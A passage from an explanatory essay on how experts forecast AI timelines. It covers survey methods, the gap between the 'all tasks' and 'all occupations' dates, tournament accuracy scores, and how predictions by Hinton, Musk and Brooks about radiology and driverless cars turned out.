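In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) checked how much the method affects the results. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it can match two of a person's points exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98 percent. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that passed through all three points, but the group's forecast hardly changed. Using the median of the curves instead of the mean also made little difference to the year when the group's forecast reached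 50 percent, though it made the group look more certain.

A group average can also stay low for a very long time if a minority thinks the event is very unlikely ever to happen. For automating all occupations, the 2023 average reached 20 percent in 2051 and 50 percent in about 2110 (Adamczewski's figure; the published one is 2116), but it didn't reach 80 percent until 2843. Respondents' probabilities for 2100 fell into two large clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty, which the single 50 percent year of 2116 doesn't show.

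The format of the questions affects the forecasts more than the mathematics does. Grace and colleagues found that people asked to give years put a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while the answers of people asked to give probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts had assigned the two formats at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions. The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

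### Why all tasks came out 69 years before all occupations

The 69-year gap between the respondents' forecasts of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations is even harder to explain. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as examining patients, operating and talking to families. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do the tasks in a surgeon's job and in every other job. So the date for all occupations should be about the same as the date for all tasks, or earlier.

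Different people answered the two questions (1,714 for tasks and 774 for occupations), but chance differences between random groups of that size would be far smaller than 69 years. All four surveys also found a gap of more than 50 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questionnaires. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That could make its dates a little earlier, but few researchers are likely to expect a disruption big enough to delay AI by 69 years. The other difference looks more important: before answering about all occupations, people had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an existing job that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it.

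A respondent who has just predicted that machines won't replace a particular kind of worker until 2100 can't easily say that machines will replace all workers by 2047. A respondent asked only about "every task" may think of typical tasks, perhaps ones done at a desk, and overlook the hardest. This explanation is a guess, but AI Impacts could test it by asking half of the respondents about all occupations without first asking about particular ones.

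Adamczewski treated the two versions as one question and weighted them equally, which gave a 50% chance by 2073. He combined them because he looked at seven publications that cited dates from the 2023 survey, and six reported only the date for tasks. He preferred to give a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. But researchers who noticed the contradiction might not choose 2073. Some might move their date for occupations decades earlier, and others might realise that they had underestimated what "every task" includes. Adamczewski also mentions that expert opinion on this question may simply be unstable.

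### Which differences are real disagreements

Disagreement is clearest among people who answered the same question in the same format at the same time. In 2023, among those who supplied years for the task question, the middle 70 percent put the 50% year between 2030 and 2073, or 7 to 50 years away. They had all read the same definition and the same instruction about disruption. They may have pictured "every task" differently, which could explain part of that range, but probably not all of it.

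Comparisons between surveys are harder to interpret. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median year of 2050 for AGI, but only on the condition that it arrives before 2100, which they thought 80 percent likely. Overall, then, they gave AGI about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). On the same condition, they gave it a 75 percent chance of arriving before 2065, or about 60 percent overall (0.8 × 0.75). The year by which they gave AGI an even chance overall would therefore be roughly 2057. This estimate is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers, but it suggests that the 2050 figure makes the panel's forecast look several years earlier than it was.

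The panel's date is still surprisingly late, because its definition leaves out physical work. AI Impacts' respondents had to consider tasks such as installing the wiring in a house, yet they gave an earlier date, 2042. Other differences in wording might explain the gap. AI Impacts asked what would be feasible, whereas the panel was predicting when a system would be on sale at a reasonable price and when most of its members would agree that it was AGI. The panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect slower progress than people who build AI systems.

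Metaculus's forecast of 2032 is 18 years earlier than the experts' 2050, and different definitions of human-level AI probably explain some of the gap. A system could pass Metaculus's four tests and still be a poor lawyer or accountant. People who choose to forecast AI on a website may also be unusually interested in rapid progress. Nobody can tell how much of the gap would remain unless both groups are asked the same question.

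The groups disagree less about the near future. The institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80 percent success on METR's test. The experts gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. But the experts expected AGI to take another 20 years after that. In Kokotajlo's scenario, superintelligence arrives about a year after automated programming, because the automated programmers speed up AI research.

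AI Impacts has asked researchers about this kind of feedback. In 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 20 percent chance that the world's technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Much of the disagreement about dates is therefore about what will happen once AI can do most programming. Someone who expects experiments, factories or regulation to slow progress can accept Kokotajlo's short-term forecasts and still expect AGI in 2050.

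### Why Ford's group gave such late dates

Ford's group looks most unusual when compared with Müller and Bostrom's survey, partly because Ford compared his mean of 2099 with figures that were mostly medians. Müller and Bostrom's mean was 2081, only 18 years earlier. But their median was 2040 and Ford's was 2093, a gap of 53 years, so the choice of average doesn't explain the whole difference.

Their definition was also fairly easy to meet, since a machine only had to match a typical person in most professions. When AI Impacts asked about harder standards in 2016, the answers were 2061 for all tasks and 2136 for all occupations, and Ford's median falls between the two. Ford let his interviewees decide what human-level AI meant, so we don't know what standard they used. If they imagined something as capable as a good worker in every job, their dates were not unusual for the time.

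Where Ford's interviewees worked may also have affected their forecasts. In the 2016 survey, respondents with first degrees from Asia expected machines to be able to do every task in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it to take 74. The North American forecast is therefore 2090, very close to Ford's median. Most of his interviewees worked in the United States, although several had been educated elsewhere.

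Two other explanations are plausible, but there is no direct evidence for either. Ford placed only seven of the 23 among the leading supporters of deep learning, and the others may have expected the technology to stall. He also asked for a date during a long conversation about what AI still couldn't do. That could have brought the hardest problems to mind and so had the same effect as AI Impacts' questions about particular jobs.

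Fame is a less likely cause. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, neither seniority nor citation count predicted the dates a researcher gave. The format of Ford's question doesn't explain the later dates either. He named a probability and asked for a year, and AI Impacts got earlier dates that way than when it named a year and asked for a probability.

### How the earliest forecasts have changed

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. In December 2025, it replaced its forecasting model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding.

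The new model starts from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. When the AI Futures Project updated the forecast in August 2026, it moved the dates slightly earlier. By November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code it merged. But a company could reach that figure and still need its engineers to decide what to build and to check the results.

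That same month METR published an investigation of Anthropic's research. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. If so, the December 2025 model probably underestimated early speed-ups. Mowshowitz says the report led many people to shorten their forecasts.

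In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam argues that these forecasts rely too heavily on tests with clear right answers. He points to data OpenAI has published on the tasks its own staff give to AI. In that data, he says, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Ordinary work is messier than a test, and he thinks the gap is widening.

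METR's estimate and Naam's could both be correct, because METR compared models' scores on a capabilities index while Naam looked at everyday tasks inside a company. But five months of data from one company is a short record. An intelligence explosion in 2027 would also require AI to do the messy parts of research, including deciding which experiments are worth running.

Some of Ford's interviewees now take such early dates seriously. Hinton and Bengio co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), which treats the full automation of AI research within a few years as a real possibility. That is a weaker claim than naming a year by which AGI is 50 percent likely, and people who expect AGI much later could agree with it. Even Kokotajlo allows for a long delay. In January 2026 he gave superintelligence a 10 percent chance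 of arriving by 2027 and a 10 percent chance of not arriving until after 2195.

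## How well experts' predictions have matched events

Many of AI researchers' predictions can now be checked because their dates have passed, although it is too early to judge a forecast of AGI for 2050. Researchers have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests, but in some of their best-known predictions they expected changes in hospitals and cars far too soon.

AI researchers have both overestimated and underestimated the speed of progress. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that machines would need about ten more years to beat the best Go players. AlphaGo did it less than two years later.

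In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from 1950. More than a third of the predictors said it was 15 to 25 years away. Experts' dates looked much like non-experts', and newer predictions looked much like those that had already failed. If the predictors had been following real progress, the predicted wait would probably have shrunk over the decades.

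People who don't expect human-level AI for a century rarely announce a date, so a collection of public predictions will lean towards early ones. Armstrong and Sotala also counted a 1972 survey by Donald Michie as one prediction, although 67 computer scientists answered it and most of them thought human-level AI was decades away.

### Milestones from the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked researchers about 32 specific tasks as well as human-level AI, giving each participant a random selection of the questions. In these surveys, a task is "feasible" once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. A task can therefore become feasible before anyone does it, so a public demonstration shows only the latest date it could have become feasible.

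The table compares some of the 50% years given in 2016 with later events. The last task refers to the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates.

| Task | 50% year given in 2016 | What happened | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in July 2019, though not in a tournament | Its developers, over 10,000 hands |
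| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | Still not reached in spring 2020 | A regular contest |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Robots can fold laundry, but nobody appears to have shown one that meets this standard | Nobody |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | Agent57 beat a human baseline on a standard set of 57 games in March 2020 | DeepMind |
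| Write a school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | GPT-4 got the top grade on a US history exam that includes essays in March 2023 | OpenAI |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | A DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems in November 2025, when the best human score was 90 | DeepSeek |

The Atari and Angry Birds forecasts come from *Atari early*, a post by the survey's organisers, who warned against reading much into one or two results. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late. The laundry forecast was too early, and laundry is the only task in the table that needs a robot.

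In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked the whole list of milestones. The researchers' probabilities implied that AI would have reached about nine of them by early 2023, and he judged that it had reached ten. The totals are close, but that doesn't show that the researchers knew which milestones AI would reach.

Levermore measured that with the Brier score. You count an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtract this from the forecaster's probability, square the difference, and average the results. Suppose someone gives a 70 percent chance that a model will pass a certain exam this year and a 20 percent chance that a robot will fold laundry at human speed. If the model passes and the robot doesn't, the score is

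((0.7 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)²) ÷ 2 = (0.09 + 0.04) ÷ 2 = 0.065

A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers of 2016 did only a little better than that, at 0.21. If Levermore scored all 32 tasks, giving every task the same 31 percent chance would also have scored about 0.21. So the researchers judged the overall pace well but showed little skill at predicting which tasks AI would achieve.

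Levermore cautioned that he counted only public achievements, so laboratories may have reached more milestones in private. He also often rounded the researchers' probabilities down, which hurt their score, and some of his judgements were subjective. After publishing, he changed his mind about two milestones, the video game StarCraft and a program's ability to explain its moves in games, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. A commenter on the post thought ChatGPT could explain its moves, because it had done so plausibly when playing chess until it began making illegal ones.

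The same reader was harsher about the 2022 survey, complaining that its respondents had expected several milestones to take about five years when ChatGPT reached them within months, and that AI had clearly reached at least one of them before the survey. Scott Alexander was kinder to the earlier group in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), joking that nobody had predicted the AI revolution except the 352 experts AI Impacts had asked to predict it.

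In 2023 the forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier. But Grace and colleagues also compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and 15 had moved later, which is odd after seven years of rapid progress. One likely cause is that AI Impacts kept all the old tasks on the list, including any that AI could already do. Respondents had to say how many years away each task was, and unless they knew AI could already do it and answered "zero", their answer put its date in the future. For example, a researcher who works on robot hands may not have heard of Agent57.

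The 2023 respondents also gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and fine-tune a language model by itself. Coding agents in 2026 can probably do both, though nobody appears to have tested them against the survey's exact wording.

### The forecasting tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, climate or biology, and others were superforecasters. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the participants worked through four stages of discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to give reasons that improved others' forecasts. They made the last changes to their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

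By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, as it reported in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned AI's results on well-known tests. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened, from Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

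| Result | Domain experts (%) | Superforecasters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| Best score on MMLU | 25 | 7.2 |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5 | 20.1 |
| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6 | 2.3 |

The experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did worse on all four questions. On the Olympiad question alone, the experts' Brier score would be (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters' would be about 0.95. The Olympiad's own markers confirmed Google DeepMind's gold-medal score, so there is little doubt that the event happened.

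An event given an 8.6 percent chance does sometimes happen, so one surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was unreasonable. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because all four depended on the progress of large language models. A forecaster who misjudged that progress would have got all four wrong.

The participants made the opposite mistake about green technology and overestimated its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

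The institute's newer panel of experts has also underestimated how well models do on tests. Its median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test made from programming contests, was 14 percent, but a model scored 33 percent. The developers release new sets of problems over time, and some sets may be easier than others, so the comparison is exact only if the forecast and the score refer to the same set.

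Forecasters who answered a survey about 2025 did better. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* compares the results with the median of the participants' median predictions. These predictions were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. These forecasters had an easier task than those of 2022 because they were predicting only a year ahead and had already seen language models improve quickly.

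### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Nine years later, American hospitals wanted more radiologists than ever. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year and that radiologists earned about $520,000 on average. Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage worse, since American doctors train in radiology for about five years after medical school.

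He was closer to the truth about some kinds of scan. Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a trial in Sweden with 80,000 women having breast X-rays, which two radiologists normally examine. When AI chose which images needed a second reader, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. AI was still well behind radiologists on harder cases in September 2025, when Suvrankar Datta and colleagues tested models on 50 difficult scans. GPT-5 diagnosed 30 percent correctly, compared with 83 percent for experienced radiologists. Newer models have probably narrowed that gap.

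Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Limiting the claim to image analysis doesn't justify his advice, because radiologists do other work that a hospital would still need. They also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and one study found that they spent only about a third of their time interpreting images. A hospital also has to consider who is legally responsible for a missed tumour, which has little to do with how well a network recognises one.

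### Driverless cars

Elon Musk has made some of the best-known predictions about driverless cars. *AGI Has Been Delayed*, a May 2019 blog post by Brooks, quotes a journalist's list of them. In 2015 Musk predicted that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in them in about two years, and in 2019 he expected that within a year there would be a million cars that needed no attention from a driver. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) mentions another forecast from 2015, that there would be a fully autonomous Tesla in 2018 and that regulators would approve it by 2021. None of these predictions came true on time. In reply to the claim about a million cars, Brooks correctly predicted that there would be no Tesla taxis on ordinary roads without a safety driver at the end of 2020.

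People with less reason to exaggerate than Musk, who had cars to sell, were also too optimistic. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless-car project, once hoped that his son wouldn't need a licence because such cars would be plentiful by 2020. By 2019 he expected them to spread over the next 30 to 50 years. A reader of Brooks's post objected that Urmson still expected tens of thousands of driverless vehicles within five years. In August 2025, a little more than six years later, Waymo had about 1,800 taxis in five American cities, according to an estimate cited by Brooks (2026) in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Urmson was right that small services would come first, but he overestimated their size by at least a factor of ten.

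Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 predictions that executives had made by 2017 about driverless cars. By his count, 18 of them were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He predicted that some things would happen by a given year and that many would not happen before a given year, and he marked others "not in my lifetime". In January 2026 he concluded that his predictions had "held up pretty well", but that he had been a little too optimistic overall. That summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged seven more predictions early, leaving 19 open.

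| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right, because large language models arrived in 2023 |
| A conversational agent with long-term memory that doesn't repeat itself | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023, in use in 2025 | Too optimistic, because the models lack proper memory |
| A driverless taxi with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo looks like this but needs human help |
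| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Right, decided early |
| A robot that carries parcels from a van into a house | Laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2025, in use no earlier than 2028 | Right, and much further off than he thought |

It is generous to credit Brooks with predicting the next big thing beyond deep learning, since large language models are themselves a product of deep learning. He admits that he had no idea language models would be the next big thing. His reasoning about timing was better, since he had said that the key paper already existed, and the transformer paper had come out in 2017.

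Critics mostly dispute Brooks's verdict on Waymo. In his January 2025 update, he wrote that its San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the taxi he had predicted, which would put it eight years ahead of his date. He doesn't count this as a miss, because Waymo's staff help cars that get stuck. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights sent requests for staff to confirm what to do. The staff couldn't answer them all quickly enough, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

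Waymo disagrees that help from remote staff makes its cars less than fully autonomous. In *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars*, Hiltzik quotes a spokesman who said that staff choose between paths when a car is confused, but that nobody can drive it from a distance. Brooks's condition dates from at least January 2019, when he wrote that "driverless" meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", though suggesting a path isn't quite the same as operating a car.

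He has also applied the condition unevenly. He agreed to count services like Waymo's when he judged his prediction about 50 cities. If he also counted them for his prediction about a free choice of pick-up, that prediction would be wrong by about eight years. On the fairest reading, he was too pessimistic about what a passenger in San Francisco could buy, but right that companies would take far longer than they promised to run cars without any human help.

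A "no earlier than" date is also a fairly safe prediction, because it fails only if the event happens before that date. Brooks predicted no permanent colony on Mars before 2036. He now calls this wildly optimistic, yet he expects to mark it "not wrong". If he had instead given a probability for each year, he would lose points for expecting a colony too early.

Predictions that something dramatic won't happen in the next year are usually right, whatever the forecaster's theory, and this often improves sceptics' records. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He also predicts that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that household robots will be mostly demonstrations in 2026. Such predictions are still worth making when companies promise the opposite.

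### Whether expertise helps

In the 2022 tournament, experts forecasting in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both did far better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

The experts were less wrong on the AI tests. The 2022 results suggest that specialist knowledge is most useful when a technology is changing quickly and past trends are a poor guide. On other questions, individual forecasters did no better than a formula that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but still no better than extending the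 trend.

Hinton's mistake shows how narrow expertise can be. He knew a great deal about image recognition but much less about radiologists' daily work. Brooks tries to avoid making predictions outside his expertise. In 2018 he nearly predicted when Bitcoin, then worth more than $12,000, would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about pricing it. The price later passed $100,000. Even in a field he follows closely, he failed to foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase the launch rate of its Falcon 9 rocket.

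### Tests, products and the physical world

Experts have not consistently underestimated AI on benchmarks or overestimated its use in practice. Revenue forecasts for 2025 were too low because forecasters underestimated how much people would pay for AI, and some benchmark forecasts were too optimistic. Kokotajlo and two colleagues from the AI Futures Project finished 41st, 10th and 16th among 413 participants in the 2025 survey, but each did worst on a programming or research test where he had expected faster progress than occurred.

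The difficulty of building and running physical machines explains more of the errors. The forecasts for laundry, driverless cars, hydrogen and carbon capture all depended on such machines, and all were too optimistic. People can start using a chatbot on the phone they already own, and its developer can improve it for everyone at once, whereas a driverless taxi company has to buy cars, win over each city and deal with fallen trees and blacked-out traffic lights. These few cases weren't chosen at random, so the pattern may have other exceptions besides the Falcon 9.

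### What short-range accuracy says about distant dates

So far, people who forecast the near future well don't agree about the distant future. If they did, that would be a good reason to trust their long-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risks were all close to zero. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

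The AI Futures Project notes that the 2025 group was about right on benchmarks, and that its median forecast for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. It says this would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. The caveat is justified, because the 2025 results can't show whether a model with those scores could replace a lawyer.

A result that surprises two groups can still be evidence about which one has the better picture of AI progress. The experts had given the Olympiad gold medal a probability of 8.6 percent and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, a ratio of about 3.7 to 1. If you had thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture, this result alone should have raised your probability for the experts to about 79 percent (8.6 ÷ 10.9). It doesn't show whether either group's picture was good, since both thought the event unlikely.

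In 2019 Brooks argued that AGI can't arrive before fully driverless cars, because a machine with all human abilities must be able to drive. Urmson had put those cars 30 to 50 years away. The argument is valid if AGI has to include physical skills, but it doesn't apply to definitions that cover only office work. Its timeline also depends on Urmson's guess, which is itself a long-range forecast.

Many more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. For example, the experts gave a 9 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance.
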